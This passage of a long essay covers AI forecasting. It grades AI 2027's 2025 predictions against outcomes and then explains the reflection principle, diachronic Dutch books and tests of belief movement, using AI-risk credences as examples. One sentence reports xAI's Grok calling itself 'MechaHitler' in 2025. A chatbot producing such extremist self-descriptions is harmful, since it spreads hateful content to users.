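Kokotajlo and his co-authors made *AI 2027* easier to grade by including many numbers. Their first results, published in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), are expressed as a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

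Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged by category, but the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. The figures for individual predictions are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. As a hypothetical example, if all seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, ran at 55%, the mean over predictions would be (7 × 100% + 8 × 55%) / 15, or 76%, and the mean over the five categories would be (100% + 4 × 55%) / 5, or 64%.

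The AI Futures Project prefers the category figure because it is more uncertain about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. This reason is sensible, and the figure is also less flattering to the project than the alternative.

The average conceals large differences between measures:

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had AI solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-engineering tasks, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
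- **Revenue.** The authors predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. (Annualised revenue is the revenue of a recent month multiplied by 12.)
- **Competition.** The leading company in the story is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors put the real lead at zero to two months.
- **Help with AI research.** This was behind pace, mainly because the authors now think that AI was helping less at the start of 2025 than they had assumed.

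The scenario's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon could count as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model that matched the scenario, which is the better test of the model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had published, which contained an error, but that comparison is the better test of what readers saw.

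The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents arrived but were unreliable and struggled to win a mass audience, while specialised coding agents spread quickly. Some of these predictions were easy, and the authors admit that their account of how companies train AI to follow rules was already true when they published it. They were unsure how to grade their prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users were partly responsible, and the prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked.

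A multiplier can also adjust the scenario's dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also adjusted for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both calculations assume that events will follow the scenario's path, only more slowly, and neither can show whether they will. AI might, for instance, become excellent at coding but remain poor at choosing which experiments to run.

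In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of AI progress to roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo used 75%, which the group estimated would bring Automated Coder in mid-2027. Part of the rise may come from a change in what the group counted. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it now graded AI's help with research inside the companies separately from the help available to the public. The difference between the February and August estimates therefore doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up.

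The revision also recorded new misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a national priority, but the group saw no sign of this. The leading American companies were also less secure than in the story. The biggest error concerned public attention. The group thought people were talking about AI much more than a year earlier, but the poll it had chosen to measure this had barely moved, and it wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure. That is a reasonable doubt, but forecasters who replace a measure after seeing the result make their own record look better.

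The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. Those grades call for some caution, because Kurzweil's assessment of his own record differed from the volunteers' assessment. The project published a spreadsheet of its numerical predictions, so other people can check those grades, as AI Impacts did with Armstrong and Sotala's data. The qualitative grades are harder to check. For example, one commenter complained that the project had never specified how often a company must update its models for the updates to count as "frequent".

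### Numerical forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, an AI information site, surveyed 421 people about what the state of AI would be a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers. Most respondents had some experience of AI but were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

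| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
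| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts were good for two of the five benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. On Cybench, some respondents did not extrapolate from past scores, and many expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make their systems look dangerous.

Forecasts that overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified may not have overestimated what AI could do, because the test may have been partly unfair. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% of questions in which earlier checks had found errors, a share that led Epoch AI's reviewer to doubt that faulty questions had held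 scores down. A system that correctly solved every problem might therefore score only about 84%, below both the survey's forecast of 88% and the 85% in *AI 2027*.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on out-of-date numbers for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure accounts for around 40% of the forecast's shortfall, and the rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year.

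Cotra, who came third out of the 421, made the same error. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for most of the benchmarks had been somewhat too high and that she had "completely bombed" on revenue, with a forecast of about $17 billion. She noted that this was the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical usefulness.

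Her forecasts for the end of 2026 are not yet due, but revenue is again running ahead of her forecast. Her median for the three companies together was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI had passed $40 billion. Those two figures add up to more than $105 billion, close to her median with several months left. Her forecast of 169 for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index looks close, since the leading system scored 167 in September.

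The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework.)

Forecasters often grade such probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Here the score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill, but the weapons forecast was a clear underestimate. Many respondents rightly doubted that AI would devise new kinds of weapon, but they overlooked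 that it might help people with only basic training. That help was enough to raise the rating.

### Superforecasters and experts

Respondents who sign up for a survey through an AI newsletter probably follow AI closely. Forecasters chosen for their accuracy on other topics have done worse on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, in which superforecasters and subject experts also made predictions about the next few years. In 2025 the institute checked these near-term predictions, which included the scores AI would reach on three benchmarks by mid-2025 and whether it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

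Across these four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The worst miss was on the Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off despite their better general record.

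In 2026 the institute drew a similar conclusion about its expert panel, whose median year for AGI is 2050 if AGI arrives this century. It said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This evidence is weaker than the tournament's, because a forecast for 2030 that looks too low in 2026 could still prove right if progress slows.

Forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Correcting a new forecast for past errors therefore depends on who made it and what it predicts. For example, superforecasters' estimates of benchmark scores have been too low, but that doesn't justify raising the AI Futures Project's estimates.

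### What short-range accuracy can test

An accurate forecast for next year supports a long-range theory only if rival theories predicted something different. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores on average than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's small advantage was not statistically significant. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects the most important changes to take decades, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in the economy, so high scores next year would not be evidence against his view.

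A year of successful forecasts can raise a theory's probability only slightly if a rival theory made the same results almost as likely. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to a theory of explosive progress, and the theory made the past year's results 60% likely while its rival made them 50% likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's odds of 30 to 70 by 60/50, which gives 36 to 70 and raises the probability from 30% to 34%.

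Several successes in the same year may also amount to little more than one. Epoch AI notes that systems which do well on one of the survey's benchmarks tend to do well on the others, perhaps because all of them measure the same underlying ability. If the errors of n forecasts have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as informative as this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

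Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts (5 / 4.2). The real correlation was probably lower, because respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench in the same year. Still, someone who correctly guessed that AI would improve quickly in 2025 would have done well on most of the benchmark questions without knowing anything about the effects of that improvement.

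The consequences that make *AI 2027* alarming depend on AI automating research and turning out to be misaligned. Revenue of $20 billion is almost no evidence for or against either claim. Kokotajlo told Collier that his success with the 2021 scenario should count for something, but that *AI 2027* has to get many more technological transitions right, including an intelligence explosion.

Collier remarked that at almost any moment in history, it would have been correct to predict that no industrial revolution was imminent. Kokotajlo replied that people who reasoned this way have done badly on AI for a decade. Both can be right, because forecasters who expect things to continue as they are score well when judged year by year. If someone predicts no upheaval every year for a century and one comes in the last year, they have still been right 99 times out of 100.

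## What a forecaster's expected future beliefs require of present ones

Forecasters of transformative AI often change their minds, as Cotra did when she shortened her median timeline by about ten years, so anyone making a forecast today can expect to revise it. A forecaster who has some idea of what she will later believe already has useful information, and philosophers have worked out rules for using it.

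### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which tells people to treat their future selves as experts. In symbols:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Here A is any claim, P₀ is a person's credence now, P₁ is her credence at a later date, and the vertical bar means "given that". For example, Maria's credence today that transformative AI will arrive by 2032, given that next year she will put the chance at 40%, should also be 40%.

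Maria does not know what she will believe next year, but she can list some possibilities.

| Her credence next year in arrival by 2032 | How likely she is to hold it |
|---|---|
| 70% | 30% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% |

By the rules of probability, her overall credence is the average of her credences on each supposition, weighted by how likely each one is. The reflection principle fixes those credences at 70%, 40% and 25%, so her credence today should be 0.3 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% + 0.2 × 25%, or 46%. More simply, her present credence should equal her expected future credence. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and another example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

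People who revise their beliefs in the standard way satisfy the simpler rule automatically. The standard way is conditionalisation: on learning E and nothing else, a person adopts as her new credence in A the credence she previously had in A given E. Suppose that Maria will learn next year either that E is true or that it is false. Her present credence in A is then:

P₀(A) = P₀(E) × P₀(A | E) + P₀(not E) × P₀(A | not E)

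If she plans to conditionalise, her credence in A will be P₀(A | E) if she learns E and P₀(A | not E) otherwise. The right-hand side is therefore also her expected future credence in A.

### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended his principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts as fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose that Maria is 80% sure that, after trying next year's AI systems, she will give Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Today she thinks that even if she comes to say 50%, the chance will be only 20%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three bets:

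1. Today she sells the bookmaker, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2030. The sale goes through only if she says 50% next year. She considers the price fair because on that condition she gives Automated Coder a 20% chance.
2. Today she also bets on her own opinion. She wins $6 if she says 50% next year and pays $24 if she does not. At 80% this is fair too, since 0.8 × $6 equals 0.2 × $24.
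3. Next year, if she says 50%, she buys the ticket back for $50, which by then seems fair.

If she says 50% next year, she loses $30 on the ticket and wins $6 on the side bet, for a net loss of $24. If she does not, she loses $24 on the side bet and the other bets do not happen. She loses $24 in both cases, whether or not Automated Coder arrives.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the argument's conditions. Maria must have a definite credence today about Automated Coder conditional on her saying 50% next year. Her way of revising beliefs must also give her a definite credence next year, and she must now assign some chance to that credence being 50%. The argument also assumes that a credence commits a person to bets at the matching price. Some philosophers replied that Maria would foresee the third bet and refuse the other two.

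David Christensen raised a deeper objection in 1991. If Anna gives Automated Coder a 20% chance and Ben gives it 50%, a bookmaker can buy the ticket from Anna for $20, sell it to Ben for $50 and keep $30, but that is no reason to call either of them irrational. Christensen thought that one person's beliefs at two dates need not fit together any better than two people's beliefs do.

Skyrms (1993) answers that coherence over time applies to a strategy, which includes both today's credences and a plan for revising them. If Maria already plans to revise her credences in a way that guarantees a loss, her plan is flawed today. Briggs adds that nobody could reason or plan ahead if their earlier and later beliefs were no more connected than those of two strangers.

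This defence works better for a change of mind Maria intends than for one she only fears. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the case for the reflection principle depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. If those assumptions are dropped, a person can violate the principle without facing a sure loss, as long as she conditionalises and her credences obey the rules of probability. A person who follows any other rule for revising beliefs still faces a sure loss. The bets therefore give Maria a stronger reason to conditionalise than to trust whatever she will believe next year.

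### Direction and expectation

The rule applies only to the average movement of a forecaster's beliefs, so a forecaster can still predict which way they will probably move. If Maria is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to read the result, she should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise. It will probably rise by one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. The two possible changes balance on average, because 0.99 × 1 equals 0.01 × 99.

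Joe Carlsmith, whose argument the MTAIR researchers turned into a model, gave an AI example in 2023. Someone is 80% sure that a future system, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will give a 50% chance to an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and if it is not, she will give 10%. Her credence now should be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

She is 80% confident that she will become more worried, but only by eight points. Otherwise, her estimate will fall by 32 points. If she moved to 50% today because she expects the rise, she would be ignoring the 20% chance that GPT-6 will disappoint.

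A person should often expect to become more confident in what she already believes. If Maria thinks advanced AI will probably be safe, she should usually expect the evidence to reassure her. If she instead grows steadily more worried, she has reason to check whether she underestimated the danger at the start.

There are exceptions, one of which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. She is 80% sure that she will see no sign and that her estimate will rise to 10%, even though she expects to survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe may be in a similar position. Her worry should grow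 as the arrival becomes more certain, and fall again only once she can tell that the systems are safe.

Forecasts of dates also move in predictable directions. Maria gave transformative AI a 22% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 52% chance by the end of 2033. If it has not arrived by the end of 2029, which she considers 78% likely, her chance of arrival by 2033 will fall to 30/78, or 38%, assuming she learns nothing else. If it has arrived, the chance will be 100%. The probability-weighted average of the two is still 52%, but she will probably become less confident in arrival by 2033.

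The rule does not apply to her median year. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2029, her median will move from 2033 to 2037. If it has, she will know whether it arrived in 2027, 2028 or 2029. The average of these results is about 2035, two years later than her median today, even though her credences all follow the rule. A predictable shift in a forecaster's median year is therefore not a sign of bad reasoning, unlike a predictable average shift in her credence that transformative AI will arrive by a given year.

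### How much a credence can grow

The same rule limits how likely a large change of mind can be. Let p be Maria's credence in some claim, and let q be the chance that this credence will ever grow to x times its present size. Now imagine that she stops revising it as soon as it does. This does not change the average, because at every point her expected later credence equals the credence she has then. Her final credence is xp with probability q, and otherwise it is at least zero. Since the average must equal p:

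p ≥ q × xp, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

A forecaster should never think her credence has more than a 50% chance of doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. If Maria gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, she should think it at most 10% likely that her credence will ever reach 10%. It could be that likely only if her credence were certain to fall to zero otherwise. If she thinks nothing could take her credence below 0.5%, she should give it at most about a 5% chance of reaching 10%.

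Someone who gives an outcome a very small probability should also think it unlikely that she will ever give it a much larger one. Carlsmith considered a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five million. The chance that this sceptic will ever reach 1% must be no more than one in 50,000. If she thinks the next system will probably be impressive, seeing that it is should not move her anywhere near 1%. The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives safety a 0.01% chance, and should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever raise that figure to 1%.

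A forecaster can also use the rule to find a minimum for her present credence. Carlsmith imagined someone who gives a catastrophe less than one chance in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has endorsed the argument for it. If there is a 10% chance that one will, and an endorsement would raise her credence above 1%, then to be consistent she must already have a credence above 0.1 × 1%, or one in a thousand.

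Repeated swings are also unlikely. If Maria's credence is 20%, the chance that it will ever reach 30% is at most 20/30, or two in three. From there, the chance that it will fall back to 20% is at most 70/80, because her credence that the claim is false would have to grow from 70% to 80%. The probability of one full swing is therefore at most 7/12, and that of ten in a row is at most (7/12)¹⁰, which is less than 0.5%. Someone who expects to alternate between two figures every few weeks for a year does not expect to respond to evidence coherently.

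Carlsmith reported that his worry varied from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so different considerations seem important at different times. If so, an average of his estimates over many days probably reflects all the evidence better than any one day's estimate.

The limits also assume that the first number was a considered opinion. Carlsmith imagined someone pressed to give the chance that a potato will be the next American president. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. Her answer has grown by a factor of ten billion within seconds, but it would be silly to accuse her of ignoring the one-in-ten-billion limit on the chance of such a rise, because she had no precise credence when she gave the first number.

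### Carlsmith's own estimate

Carlsmith found that he had made the kind of mistake the rule is meant to catch. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the necessary systems by then at 65%. Since the catastrophe requires the systems, its chance if they exist was 5/65, or about 8%. Once they existed, he would therefore have to be about 92% confident that people would avoid such a catastrophe by 2070.

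When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel that confident. If he had expected to put the risk at 20%, his figure in 2021 should have been at least 0.65 × 20%, or 13%. He more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing it, but he was not sure how much of the increase came from new evidence and how much from correcting an error.

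He thought the error arose because a distant danger feels abstract. In the GPT-6 example, a forecaster thinking about the system from a distance might give a catastrophe a 20% chance if GPT-6 is "scary smart" and 10% if it isn't. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it is, her overall credence is 18%. If she then meets the system, finds it scary smart and jumps to 50%, she has behaved like Maria with the bookmaker. If she had foreseen her reaction and trusted it, she would have said 42% from the beginning.

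Whether to trust that reaction is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith tends to trust it, because his future self will have seen much more of how AI turned out. He also insists that a forecaster who would defer to a more frightened future self should defer to a calmer one too. Machines that beat people at chess, for example, turned out to be less alarming than some had expected.

None of this is a reason to stay close to an old estimate that now looks wrong. If the sceptic who said one in five million comes to think that 20% is right, she should say 20%, however unlikely her earlier self would have thought the change. Her first estimate may have been a mistake, and conditionalising from it would preserve the mistake.

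### When not to defer to a future self

A later opinion can be worse than an earlier one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying who knows that, once on board, she will think a crash much more likely than she does now. She should not raise her estimate in advance, because seeing the cabin will give her no new information about the aircraft and she can predict that fear will distort her judgement.

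Philosophers have described more extreme cases, and Briggs collects six kinds. Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow should not start believing today that she can fly. In William Talbott's example, also from 1991, a person eating spaghetti expects to forget what she ate. Later she will remember only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten, so she will think there is a 10% chance that she ate it tonight. She should trust what she can see on her plate now over that later estimate. For the same reason, a forecaster who has spent a month studying one company's data, and expects to remember little of it in five years, should trust her present estimate over a later one made without her notes.

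Social pressure is harder to assess. Briggs's example is an agnostic considering a university where every professor believes that people may choose what to believe. She expects to leave 90% confident that God exists. She should ignore this prediction if the university would merely lower her standards of evidence, but defer to her later self if it would teach her to notice good evidence that she now overlooks. It might do some of each. A forecaster who joins an AI company and expects to share her colleagues' short timelines within a year has the same difficulty, because her colleagues have seen unpublished results but may also reward agreement.

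Expecting to be persuaded by good evidence is different from expecting to be misled. In an example from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small university thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. If she sees an 80% chance that her credence will justifiably drop to 1% and a 20% chance that it will rise to 95%, it should be about 20% now. Bovens thought she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks she should lower her credence now, provided the later evidence will be sound and she will respond to it properly. The same applies to a forecaster who is excited by a new argument about AI and knows that she has abandoned, for good reasons, most of the arguments that once excited her.

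The betting argument fails in these cases because people who have good reason to doubt their future judgement are not irrational to admit it. A bookmaker who knew about the drug could take money from the person who expects to swallow it, but Briggs argues that this reveals only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent. Maria's sure loss depends on the third bet, which she makes only after changing her mind in a way she distrusted in advance. If she refused to buy the ticket back and Automated Coder did not arrive by the end of 2030, she would be $26 ahead.

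Van Fraassen (1995) compared many of the critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. He replied with a more general version of his principle that does not rely on Dutch books. According to Briggs, Jonathan Weisberg later found that van Fraassen's argument that conditionalisation leads to reflection confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with those she thinks she might reach. Beardman (2013), in *A non-factualist defense of the reflection principle*, reports and accepts a general consensus that people who reason less than ideally need not treat their future selves as authorities.

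### Correcting for a fallible future self

Briggs shows that the original principle holds exactly when a person is certain of two things: that she will conditionalise, and that what she takes as evidence will be true. Few forecasters can be certain of either. For everyone else, Briggs gives a corrected formula:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the average amount by which r would exceed the credence that her evidence justifies by her present standards, across the situations in which she would come to say r. D is negative if she expects to be too cautious.

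One of Briggs's calculations uses an example from Patrick Maher. You are 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he has guessed wrongly. The evidence then justifies a credence of 95% in heads, but yours will be 100%, so D, the difference, is five points. Your credence in heads now, on the supposition that you will become certain of it, should therefore be 95%.

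In another version, Persi speaks quickly when he is guessing, but you will be certain of what he says anyway. Nine times out of ten your certainty will be justified, and one time in ten the evidence will justify only 50%. D is again five points (0.1 × 50), so an occasional large error can need the same correction as a constant small one.

Now suppose Maria is about to spend a year at an AI company. At the end of the year, she will have some credence that Automated Coder will arrive by 2030, and she wants to know how far to trust that credence. She thinks her colleagues' enthusiasm will lead her to overrate modest progress.

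| What she sees at the company | Chance | Credence it justifies | Credence she will have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong progress | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Modest progress | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| Little progress | 25% | 20% | 20% |

A forecaster has a 75% chance of ending the year with a credence of 60% and a 25% chance of ending it at 20%. In one third of the cases where she ends at 60%, her credence will be 30 points too high. The average overstatement, D, is therefore 10 points, and she should treat a future 60% as if it were 50%. Her credence today should be 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20%, or 42.5%. Her expected future credence is 50%, so she can predict an average rise of 7.5 points without being wrong today. If she writes the correction down and applies it at the end of the year, her corrected credences will average 42.5%, and her credence today will again equal her expected future credence.

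A forecaster may also expect to make mistakes without knowing in which direction. If she is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low when she says 60%, D is zero and she should follow the original principle. Briggs regards this as something of a lucky coincidence, because D is zero as a result of her not knowing which way she will err, not because she trusts her judgement.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, but it does not determine the size of D. A forecaster who dislikes the direction of the evidence could claim that her future self will be biased and choose a D that lets her keep her present opinion. One safeguard is to name the bias and estimate its size before the evidence arrives, then apply that correction even if she dislikes the result. The nervous flyer can check her estimate against the safety record of airlines. There is no comparable record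 for superhuman AI, so it is much harder to tell whether someone alarmed by meeting such a system is overreacting or has finally understood the danger.

### Expecting to learn new concepts

The example has so far assumed that Maria can state today every claim she will consider next year and list everything she might learn. Briggs explicitly requires that the claim have a definite credence at both dates, and that the possible bodies of evidence form a complete list, no two of which can both be true. AI forecasters often can't meet these conditions. Someone who used The Uncertain Future in 2008 could not have had a credence about METR's time horizons, because METR had not yet invented the measure.

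Maria could still apply the reflection principle to claims she understood, such as whether human-level AI would arrive by 2040. The principle refers only to her future credence, so she does not have to describe the ideas that will produce it. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that some unforeseen idea will take her credence in arrival by 2040 to about 70%, and that otherwise it will be about 40%, her credence now should be about 49%. She can base the 30% partly on how often new ideas have changed her mind before. She also has to believe that she will judge the new idea sensibly, or else correct for the errors she expects.

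If a forecaster has no view about which way new ideas will push her credence on average, she has no reason to raise or lower it today, though she should expect it to change. A separate question is how much the chance that her model is flawed should lower her confidence now.

The rule gives a forecaster no guidance on claims that she cannot yet state. Suppose that Maria divides her credence about the next 20 years between three exclusive possibilities: no disaster (85%), nuclear war (5%) and other disasters (10%). She then learns of a kind of disaster that she had never considered and decides that it deserves 15%. That is more than she had given to all other disasters together, so her earlier figures cannot all have been right. She might keep 10% for disasters that she still hasn't thought of and divide the remaining 75% between no disaster and nuclear war in their old ratio of 17 to 1, which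 would give them about 71% and 4%. Conditionalisation does not require this division, because her old credences did not include the new possibility. She should also check first that she has learned something, since Tetlock's experts raised their probabilities after merely imagining new outcomes.

A change in a word's meaning can look like a change of belief. If Maria gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 under a strict definition, and two years later gives 50% under a looser one, she may not have changed her mind. She can avoid the confusion by recording the full definition next to each forecast and, when the definition changes, giving a forecast under both the old definition and the new one.

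New methods of weighing evidence are the hardest case. Briggs's correction can handle a university that teaches people to notice a new kind of evidence, but not one that gives them good reasons to question conditionalisation itself, because the correction uses that rule as the standard for every later belief. A forecaster who expects to learn a better way of using conditionalisation can defer to the new method in advance only as far as she can guess what conclusions it will lead her to.

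## Whether published AI forecasts change as coherent beliefs should

If forecasters obey the reflection principle, nobody can predict whether their credences will rise or fall on average. Two economists have derived a second rule, about how far credences should move, which researchers can check against published forecasts. But AI forecasters mostly publish median years, and neither rule applies to those.

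### Why a median year drifts

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not already arrived. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 13.5 years, so her median forecast is 13.5 years away. If a year passes without it, the yearly chance is still 5% and her median is still 13.5 years away. Her median date therefore moves one year later for every year that passes without transformative AI.

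The forecaster's credence that transformative AI will arrive by a fixed date does not drift on average, because the small chance of a jump to 100% offsets the slight fall in each uneventful year.

How far the median forecast moves after a year without transformative AI depends on the shape of the distribution. If someone is sure that AI will arrive within ten years and thinks every date in that period is equally likely, a year without it moves the median only six months later. With Davidson's formula for semi-informative priors, the median moves two years later, because each year of failure lowers the estimated chance of success in every later year.

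### How much a credence should move

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2021, compare two quantities:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. A rise from 20% to 30% adds 0.1², or 0.01.
- **Uncertainty** is p × (1 − p), where p is the credence. It is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

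For a coherent forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, suppose that her credence goes from p to q in one step. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is then:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

She already knows p, and the value she expects for q is also p, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

For example, someone about to toss two fair coins has a 25% credence in two heads. If the first coin lands tails, her credence drops to 0%, for a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, her credence rises to 50%, and the second toss then moves it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. These cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75).

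If Maria gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and will eventually find out whether it happens, the expected sum of her squared changes in probability is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Each swing from 20% to 30% and back adds 0.02, so eight swings add 0.16. She is then back at 20%, with another 0.16 of movement still expected.

Coherent people can still change their minds often. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa calculated that a credence that starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach certainty. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. A commenter calculated an average of 1,600 steps from 20%, but objected that evidence may arrive in bursts. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening at some random time in the next ten years, and expects no warning. Her credence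 will fall by about a tenth of a point a week unless the catastrophe happens, when it will jump to 100%. Expected movement is 0.25 both here and in Kwa's example, so one can tell little about coherence from the number of revisions alone.

### What the test found

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to almost 600,000 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They also tested a website's running estimates of which team would win a baseball game, and prices on the betting exchange Betfair.

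| Forecasts | Movement divided by the fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1.20 |
| Betfair prices | 1.046 |
| Betfair prices, without very small trades | 1.012 |
| Baseball algorithm | 0.931 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than coherent beliefs should. Random reporting errors could explain this only if forecasts near 50% were typically about 13 points away from what the volunteers believed, which the economists considered implausible. Volunteers who moved their forecasts too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second, so the excess was partly a personal habit.

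Forecasts can move too much because forecasters overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to each week's benchmark scores and underreact to a rare result that should change their minds.

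### Why one series proves little

The expected movement of 0.16 is an average, so a coherent forecaster can exceed it. By the economists' simplest bound, a coherent forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement of 3.2 or more, which is equivalent to 160 swings from 20% to 30% and back. A more refined bound lowers that threshold to about 2.2, or 109 swings.

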